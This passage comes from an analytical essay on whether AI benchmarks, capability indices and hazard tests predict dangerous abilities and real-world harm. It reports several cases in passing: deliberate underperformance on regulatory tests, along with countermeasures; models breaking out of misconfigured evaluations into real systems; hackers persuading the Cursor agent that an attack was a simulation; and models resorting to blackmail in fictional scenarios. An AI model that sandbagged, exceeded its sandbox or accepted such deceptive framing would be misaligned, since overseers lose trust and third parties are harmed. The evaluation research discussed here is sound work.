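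To save money, the regulator would test in tiers. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing. The next tier sets minimum scores of 40% on GPQA Diamond and 45% on MATH, and only models that pass it would take the expensive tests of software work. These percentages are illustrative. In the example, the first tier would have exempted 19 of the 33 models from further testing, and none of the nine at or above the threshold. It would also have exempted R1, one of the strongest models of its time, because of the faulty test run.

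Under the proposal, regulators would revise the benchmarks, threshold and testing instructions every six months. They would retire a benchmark once the top three models were within one percentage point of its maximum score. They would also move the threshold so that it still separated the most advanced models from the rest. A model could therefore lose its high-impact status because its rivals improved, even if it was as dangerous as before. This fits the Act's definition but makes the status a poor guide to absolute danger.

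A developer who wants to avoid the rules might train a model to do badly on the benchmarks, or test it carelessly. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest several countermeasures:

- The regulator prescribes how to run each test, down to the prompting style and the number of runs.
- Developers may not train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. Statistical checks and whistleblowers would help to catch those who do.
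- The regulator may keep some test questions hidden.
- If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the methods the developer claims to have used, the regulator's result counts.

Reputation also discourages developers from understating a model's ability on general benchmarks, since a low score makes a product look bad to customers. This is an advantage over tests of hazardous skills, where a low score is good publicity. The protection is weaker for tests of software work, because results there depend heavily on the tools a model gets, and a developer can more easily hold back.

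Hobbhahn and colleagues concede that researchers don't fully understand what the first component represents, and that the factors can change depending on which models and benchmarks are in the table. They also leave open whether the method is suitable for identifying systemic risk. Most importantly for dangerous capabilities, they acknowledge that coding benchmarks would be ineffective for assessing biological ability.

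A companion study for the same research centre, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), keeps more detail. It proposes measuring four cognitive domains separately, then combining them to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The resulting profile shows where a model is weak, but the domains are broad mental skills such as comprehension and logical reasoning, so the profile wouldn't reveal expertise in virology either.

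### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A table with no gaps is hard to maintain, because new models rarely take old tests and old models never took the new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks in this way. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, which sets out the formula, the predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

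1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α_b*(*C_m* − *D_b*)))

where *C_m* is the model's capability, *D_b* the benchmark's difficulty and *α_b* how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *α_b* is 0.2, a model ten points above that level should score 88%.

The fitting procedure finds the values that best reproduce all the observed scores. Results from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is, which makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI set the scale's arbitrary units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

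In data that Epoch AI collected up to 1 September 2026, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the non-reasoning models before them. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, almost exactly on this trend. If the trend continues, the best score would reach about 169 in early December, with a 90% prediction interval from 165 to 175.

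Individual scores are uncertain too. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That range equals more than five months of progress at the frontier. The interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max runs from 141 to 158, so the model could be anywhere from average for its time to well ahead of the best other model.

The index is useful for comparing a new model with earlier ones. If evaluators have thoroughly tested a model at 155 and found that it can't help with a dangerous task, an ordinary general model at 145 is probably a lower priority. But a score of 155 doesn't in itself indicate danger. *General capability*, an essay on how to read such measures, argues that imperfect measurement affects the ranking of models much less than the distances between their scores. A model with a higher score is probably more capable, but a ten-point gain need not always mean the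 same increase in anything a regulator cares about.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because its unit is human working time. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

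METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs each model six times on every task. A curve fitted to the results gives the model's probability of success as a function of the human time, and the 50% time horizon is the human time at which that probability is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks. The model usually works several times faster than a person.

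The curve can be written as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *t* is the human time, *h* the 50% horizon and *β* the steepness. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first measured the model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. Those two points imply a *β* of about 0.58, so the model should succeed on about a third of 16-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is far shorter than the 50% horizon because success declines only gradually as tasks get longer.

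METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the newest models reliably. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take a person at least eight hours. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, so METR relies on estimates for the rest. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That month, METR (2026) reported that even the expanded set was nearly saturated. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

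A model's estimated time horizon depends more on the statistical modelling when few tasks are hard enough for the model. METR (2026) explained in March that correcting one mistake in that modelling lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed older models' results less.

Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that models still can't do many tasks with 80% or 95% reliability. This is a good argument against assuming that a model can replace a software engineer. It is less reassuring about misuse, because a success rate well below 50% may be enough for an attacker who can check the result and try again.

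Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, makes a criticism that matters more for danger. He argues that the tasks are unrealistic, and quotes METR's own acknowledgement that very few of them punish mistakes and none involves other agents. A real intruder faces defenders, and one careless step can alert them. METR also found that models do worse on messier tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports much shorter horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google, about 16 and 9 minutes at 80% success. (The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment.)

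A long time horizon is therefore evidence that a model can do extended technical work with little supervision, which matters for automated AI research and for a model acting on its own. It is weaker evidence that the model can hack a defended network, and almost no evidence of its ability in laboratory biology.

### Do general scores predict results on hazard tests?

The link is strongest for autonomy, where the hazard test resembles the general benchmarks. According to AIGazine, Epoch AI's index accounted for 92% of the variation in METR's time horizons (R² = 0.92). When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. If the index rose 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every four months.

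Even so, predictions for single models can be far off. The index implied a horizon of about 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, little more than half of METR's first measurement. The R² is also higher because the comparison includes models released years apart.

An index can also help detect automated AI research through its effects. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR drew on Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The speed-up on that index had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the company's use of AI, though it called that share very uncertain. A general index can show that progress has sped up, but METR needed internal data and interviews to investigate why.

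The general index is limited for measuring hacking ability because it includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI built a separate Cyber ECI with 34 additional ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used an earlier version with about fifteen and put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

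Marcus, by contrast, cites a graph by Naam showing Mythos close to the trend in general capability. If both are right, a regulator watching only the general index would have missed an unusually large jump in a dangerous skill. The comparison is loose because Epoch AI published a cyber score but no general score for the early version of Mythos Preview. Still, this is what one would expect if the link between general and dangerous capabilities is contingent.

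In biology, the best evidence links hazard to a specific skill. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested 32 models on generating biological sequences. A model's skill at producing valid sequences had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the study's measure of functional hazard. Refusal rate had almost no correlation with it (−0.05), although the models that refused more than 90% of requests all had hazard rates of 1.1% or less. Both the skill and the hazard measure are biological, so the result doesn't show that a general index would predict hazard equally well.

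*FUSE* (2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology, and separately measured their knowledge, their resistance to misuse and the severity of their harmful answers. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted misuse. A general index can therefore at best stand in for a model's knowledge, and a regulator has to test its safeguards separately.

### When a safety score measures ability

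In 2024, Ren and colleagues showed that scores on safety benchmarks can correlate with general capability, and they used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress. If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, a developer can claim safety progress without having done any safety work. For tests of dangerous capabilities, the same correlation would be useful, because evaluators could predict a hazard score from a general score that is easier to measure.

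Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined newer safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, had a rank correlation of 0.71 with R-Judge's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records. The correlation was only 0.16 with the share of safe records that a model correctly recognised. How closely R-Judge appears to track general knowledge therefore depends on how it is scored.

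Small samples can also make these correlations unreliable. That correlation of 0.16 was 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models. Many comparisons between general and hazard scores use a dozen models or fewer, so a strong correlation may not hold once more models are tested.

General scores are also a poor guide to what a model is inclined to do. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, models that scored higher on knowledge tests were somewhat more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's safety score and its rating on LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots. A regulator therefore can't treat a high general score as a sign of good or bad behaviour, but these findings don't weaken the case for using an index as a proxy for capability.

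### Models that depart from the trend

Specialised models are the clearest exceptions. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on its index despite being very capable in its own field. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model, scored about 96, while Yi-34B, a general model of almost the same size released on the same day in November 2023, scored 117. A model trained only on DNA can't answer written questions, so it would have no score at all, whatever it could do with a viral genome.

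For models whose developers filtered their training data, the index should err in the other direction and overstate the danger. Removing only hazardous biology from the training text, for example, should barely change a model's scores in mathematics and programming. How far the index overstates the danger in biology depends on whether the filter removed the ability or only some of the facts. OpenAI filtered some hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss-120b, which scores a modest 141 on the index. Yet *A Blind Spot in Alignment* reported a hazard rate of 63% for that model on one class of toxin, its second-highest rate for any model and class. This result doesn't show what the rate would have been without the filter, but it is a reason not to assume that a filtered model is safe.

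General models' results in particular fields are closer to what their general scores predict. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude models have done better at software engineering than expected from their general scores. Their shortfall in mathematics has narrowed to within a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. These differences reflect what a developer chooses to work on, and a developer that concentrated on security or biology could produce a similar gap in a more dangerous field.

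### Saturation, and whether an index can outrun it

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models. Under the index formula, the capability gap between scores of 97% and 98% is about ten times the gap between 50% and 51%. But on a test of 198 questions, one percentage point is about two questions, so luck or a few wrongly marked answers can hide a large difference in ability.

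Saturation can begin below 100%. About 5% of the tasks in CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, have descriptions too vague to identify the right flaw, so Epoch AI treats 95% as the maximum. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, notes that saturation isn't always bad, because it can mean that models have mastered a task. On a hazard test, that would be an important finding. A saturated benchmark is still useful for clearing weak models, as MMLU-Pro does in the first tier of the EU proposal.

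Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Defenders of indices argue that an index can keep replacing saturated benchmarks with new ones, and they are largely right about general capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers models from LLaMA-7B, which scores 96, to GPT-6 Astra, which scores 166, although no single test could separate models across that whole range.

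Renewal has drawbacks, however. Adding new results can shift the scores of models that haven't changed. Qwen3-Max scores 144.9 in one version of the data and 143.8 in another, a difference that could be enough to move a model across a fixed threshold. What the index measures can also change as long software tasks replace question-and-answer tests. And someone has to write the harder tests. For METR, having three professionals attempt a single 40-hour task would take 120 hours of skilled work, not counting failed attempts.

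Harder tests may also arrive too late. When Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, it looked similar to GPT-5.5, but many of the benchmarks used to compare them were close to saturated. Newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym later showed a large gap in the ability to turn known flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI published that finding in June, two months after the partners got access. Epoch AI could not find an unsaturated benchmark for the other half of the skill, which is finding unknown flaws in source code.

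## Do tests of hazardous knowledge and skill predict real-world harm?

Tests of hazardous knowledge and skill take their questions from the dangerous field itself, so they don't depend on general progress carrying over to it. The closest real outcomes researchers have measured to check these tests against are novices' success in a real laboratory, the flaws models find in widely used software, and the time programmers take to do their ordinary work.

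### What the written biology tests measure

The biology part of WMDP consists of four-option multiple-choice questions, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. The questions cover knowledge close to hazardous information but leave out the most hazardous details.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the nonprofit SecureBio, is more practical. It asks about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Because it excludes explicitly hazardous material, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. According to the report, 172 of the 279 questions need images, so a model given only the text questions takes about 38% of the test.

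Tests of this type show the model four to ten statements, and it must pick out every true one and no others. With *n* statements there are 2*ⁿ* possible answers, so a guess succeeds about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% of the time with ten. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the VCT, which is much better than it looks given such strict scoring. The latest models in that article scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

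The comparison is fairly generous to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). One early reasoning model still beat 94% of them, even on questions within their own specialities. Results like these influenced OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons.

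Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a model's knowledge helps the person using it. They recruited 57 biology novices and gave them hard problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one long computer task each, with or without models. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score.

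However, that study took place entirely on a computer, and its written results are based on ten people. The participants also knew whether they had a model's help, which may have affected how hard they tried.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. From June to August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked on five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus common in gene therapy.

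The participants received only safety training and, before random assignment, four hours of instruction on how to use language models. They had to work out the methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block risky biology requests, so those classifiers can't explain the result.

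The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

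That range is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, for the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit from models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The researchers tracked 22 stages across the four main laboratory tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger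 share of the group with models reached the stage.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

The two studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The models helped novices about three times as much on computer tasks (4.16-fold) as in the laboratory (1.4-fold), and the two intervals do not overlap. The threefold figure is rough because the tasks and participants differed. But for novices using mid-2025 models, the computer tasks clearly overstated the danger.

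### Why high scores and a null result can both be true

A novice who fails at any step of a laboratory project fails the whole project, whereas a question-and-answer test gives credit for each step separately. More than two thirds of the people with access to AI models learned to grow cells, but only one in twenty finished the core sequence.

A model's knowledge also doesn't fully reach the person using it. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often outscored novices using them. Someone who doesn't know the field can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one, or see which question to ask next. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image to them, and those who used the models most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show what healthy cells and steady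 hands look like.

The models were also often wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". This was clearest in the DNA task, which required models to analyse sequences and recommend particular materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but asked for the right ones about as often. The VCT, by contrast, asks a model to judge statements that an expert has already written, which is easier than producing a correct recommendation from scratch.

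*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports on an analysis of the trial's transcripts by SecureBio and the think tank RAND. The models frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding the novices back. This makes the null result less reassuring about the future, because a better model can stop recommending the wrong materials even though it can't steady a novice's hands. Rodriguez and colleagues show a 2026 model giving correct advice where a mid-2025 model had given wrong advice, and accuracy rising between the two. No novice acted on the advice in this comparison, so it is evidence only about the advice itself.

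In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that once people have correct advice, less protection remains than many biosecurity specialists assume, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on an experiment. Results from Hong and colleagues partly support their argument. Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to find growing cells hard, since scientists usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. However, 71 of the 76 people in that group did not finish the core sequence in eight weeks.

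The trial can't show what a novice could do with a model from late 2026. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks, and the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has since risen by about 16 points. People have also had more practice using models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk. Their upper limit of about 2.6-fold applies to the models and users of that summer.

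Newer tests come closer to daily laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that require a model to interpret raw experimental data. Older benchmarks used charts and images that scientists had selected for publication, which tend to be clearer than what a beginner sees at the bench. Using raw data should remove one reason why scores overstate practical help. But no novice takes part, so the scores still don't account for the help lost between model and user.

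### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's higher biology threshold, CB-2, concerns experts. According to MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the company's evidence on the earlier Mythos 5.1, a model would cross it if a well-resourced team could use the model to replace the extremely specialised expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. A trial with novices provides almost no evidence about whether a model crosses this threshold, because trained scientists can spot wrong answers and ask precise questions, and so may get much more out of the same model.

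In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. The strongest evidence for that judgement came from the 16-hour exercise described earlier. According to passages from Anthropic's account that Mowshowitz quotes, no report in the exercise has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model helped a lot with reading the literature and with computation, but it cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

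Other measures in the same exercise rose sharply. Graders estimated that a team without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the results achieved with Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 for those achieved with Claude Opus 5.5, a model only weeks older. In the biology scenario, 13 of the 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. The model would look much more dangerous than its predecessor if the criterion were time saved, but about the same if it were feasibility.

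Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision and thinks it unlikely that such a small improvement took the model over the threshold. He worries about a later model, because he expects someone eventually to find a way round the characteristic failures of these systems and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". This is a good objection, because if poor judgement keeps the feasibility scores low, a model with better judgement could raise them abruptly, with no warning from earlier scores at or below 3.

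The exercise is also slow and small, so it can't provide many data points. MCNAIR noted that the decision on Mythos 5.1 depended on labour-intensive human evaluations, and that the newest automated test for CB-2 that it knew of dated from May. So for experts using 2026 models, even the direction of the error is uncertain.

### Hacking tests and real software

In a capture-the-flag contest, a solution is certain to exist, and the model can check whether it has found it. A simulated network is harder because the model has to plan many steps and recover from its mistakes, but it often lacks defenders who would notice an intruder. Because both kinds of test leave out difficulties that real attackers face, they can overstate what a model would achieve against a guarded target.

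Searching for flaws in real software leaves out much less. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark measures how many of 1,829 already published software flaws a model can find. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 14.4% more than Mythos 5.1, which implies that the older model found about 78%.

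Mozilla used both versions of Mythos to look for unknown flaws in its Firefox browser, so we can compare the benchmark with a real outcome.

| Measure | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5.2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws rediscovered | about 78% | 89.6% | 1.14 times as many |
| Known flaws missed | about 22% | 10.4% | Roughly halved |
| Mozilla's measures of flaw discovery in Firefox | Not published | Not published | Roughly doubled |

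The failure rate predicted the large improvement better than the success rate, which suggested only a small one. This is plausibly because earlier Claude models had already searched Firefox, and a Mozilla engineer told Help Net Security that each round left fewer and subtler bugs. The remaining bugs were mostly ones the earlier models had missed, and Mythos 5.2 found at least half of the benchmark flaws that Mythos 5.1 missed. This is one comparison, from a company that works closely with Anthropic and did not define its measures, so the close agreement between the two figures may be a coincidence.

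The benchmark could also overstate a model's ability. The flaws are public, so a model may have read about some of them during training, and it would then do worse on flaws that nobody has described.

Mediasat reports that the new model, Mythos 5.2, scored about the same as Opus 5.5 on most of Anthropic's other hacking tests. A regulator with only those tests would have concluded that little had changed. But an unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

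Something similar had happened in April, when nearly saturated hacking benchmarks showed little difference between Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview described a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks, and Anthropic withheld the model from general release because its results on real software were so alarming. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that public access would have given attackers ways into nearly all software, including every major operating system and browser. Anthropic instead gave the model to selected defenders, and in June gave them the stronger Mythos 5, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

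The incidents of 2026 show that such skills work outside tests. In the four misconfigured evaluations described earlier, models that were supposed to attack practice targets got into other organisations' real systems. In August, according to Mediasat, hackers convinced the coding agent Cursor that a break-in was only a simulation and used it to attack seven companies. Even a hacking benchmark that measured skill perfectly would not have predicted the second case very well, because the attack also depended on how easily people could deceive the agent.

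In cyber security, the tests mostly under-predicted what models did in 2026. The gap was large for finding flaws, where performance rose 14% on the benchmark but roughly doubled in practice. These figures don't measure how much harm followed. Mozilla used the extra discoveries to repair Firefox, and an attacker with the same list would still have needed to exploit the flaws before the repairs reached users.

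### Programmers at work

Software is the field where researchers have come closest to testing benchmark predictions with proper experiments. Programming matters for automated AI research, though it is not dangerous in itself, and thousands of people do it every day under conditions researchers can observe.

METR's first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), studied sixteen experienced developers working on their own mature projects. The developers listed real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, whereas earlier studies, which mostly used artificial tasks, had found that AI made people faster.

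Nothing in the benchmark results suggested a slowdown. OpenAI's o3, released during the trial, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes on METR's self-contained test tasks. But the developers in the trial knew their code well, so AI had less to add, and their changes had to meet the standards of a real project.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the results were unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him two hours with AI but 20 hours alone. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

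Even a few missing tasks can hide most of the effect. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on four fifths of a developer's work and 90% on the rest. The average saving is 22%, but if the developer withholds the tasks with the 90% saving, the experiment measures only 5%. METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the benefit for these developers.

The table sets the experiments beside people's own estimates. The survey figures come from a separate study that METR (2026) published in May.

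| Evidence | Period | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | February to June 2025 | 19% more time per task (interval: 2% to 39% more) |
| Second trial, developers from the first | From August 2025 | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| Second trial, new developers | From August 2025 | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| Survey, looking back | March 2025 | Work worth 1.3 times as much |
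| Survey, current | March 2026 | Work worth 2 times as much |

An 18% time saving means working about 1.2 times as fast. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the second trial to help explain why METR's overall speed-up was only 6%, and found speed-ups from 5% to 25% depending on the context. With deliberately generous values for the missing tasks and developers, the overall estimate was 20%.

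People's own estimates were much higher. The survey's median respondent, when asked about speed rather than value, reported working three times as fast. METR doubts the size of these answers, partly because its own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave lower figures than any other group. The respondents' recollection of March 2025 also fits poorly with the slowdown METR measured that spring, although they were different people and were recalling the value of their work rather than its speed.

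Records from company software are another reason for caution. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of this research, describes data from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers' gains persisted into May 2026, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster than those gains. A benchmark that scores a single finished task misses these problems because colleagues deal with them later.

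For early 2025, then, the benchmarks were wrong even about the direction of AI's effect on the speed of experienced developers working on their own projects. By early 2026, METR thought AI was probably making developers faster, but its experiments could not establish by how much. Over roughly the same period, the time horizon of the best models rose about fourfold, from about three hours for GPT-5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but nothing in the trials suggests a comparable gain in productivity.

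### AI research inside a company

AI has sped up AI research more than expected. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much AI speeds up a leading developer. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and their central estimate was that it was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The result surprised METR's own team, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

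Anthropic's own staff erred far more in the other direction. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, and pointed out that speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*). With *s* = 12, the overall factor is 1.9 when *p* is about 52%. So even if the staff were right about their own tasks, delays elsewhere, such as waiting for experiments to run, could reduce a twelvefold gain to a twofold one.

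Unlike the developer trials, this study had no control group, and the index behind it covers only tasks that are easy to check. Infobae reports that METR also cautioned that progress before the acceleration may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Outsiders can't resolve this uncertainty because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

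The uncertainty already affects the decision about whether Anthropic's models have crossed the company's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, reads the findings as showing that they have. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger the threshold, and Mowshowitz objects to that decision. Greenblatt's forecast was only slightly too low if the correct figure is 1.4, but it missed most of the acceleration if the figure is 1.9.

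## Can signals from training give early warning?

Tests of hazardous skills need a finished or nearly finished model, but a training run produces measurements from its first hours. If those measurements predicted what the model would be able to do, a developer could pause the run or tighten security before a dangerous ability appeared.

### How loss falls with compute

The main measurement is loss, which falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that come next. Training loss is measured on the text the model is learning from, and validation loss on text the developer has held back. Validation loss is the better guide, because a model can lower its training loss by memorising the training text.

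Validation loss falls reliably as developers add parameters, data and compute, as Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) explain in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. A common formula for this is

*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *aC*^(−*b*)

where *C* is training compute and *L*∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate *L*∞, *a* and *b* from smaller training runs. The table uses made-up but plausible values: *L*∞ is 1.70, *b* is 0.05, and a run of 10²³ FLOP reaches a loss of 2.10.

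| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss that more compute could remove | Total loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 0.40 | 2.10 | 8.2 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.32 | 2.02 | 7.5 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.25 | 1.95 | 7.0 |

Ten thousand times more compute lowers the loss by only 7%. Halving the part of the loss that more compute can remove would take about a million times more compute (2²⁰). But loss falls smoothly as compute increases, so a developer can train a few small models, fit the formula and predict a large model's loss before training it.

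### From loss to ability

Loss is easier to predict than ability because it averages over many tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any one skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a particular skill, and learning that skill cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0.5. The average loss falls by only 0.00045, which is too small to notice.

To forecast a benchmark score, a developer has to convert the average loss into the probability of a correct answer, and that probability into a score. If an answer is *k* tokens long and the average loss per token is *ℓ*, the model writes exactly that answer with probability *e*^(−*kℓ*). With 20 tokens and a predicted loss of 0.10, the probability is 14%. If the true loss is 0.08 or 0.12, it is 20% or 9%. For an answer of 100 tokens, the same 0.02 error in the loss changes the probability more than sevenfold in either direction. Most real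 tasks accept more than one answer, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

Multiple-choice tests add another source of error. A model gets the point if it gives the correct option a higher probability than every wrong one, but loss depends only on the probability of the text that actually came next. Two models could assign the same probabilities to correct answers and still differ in how often they rank a wrong option higher.

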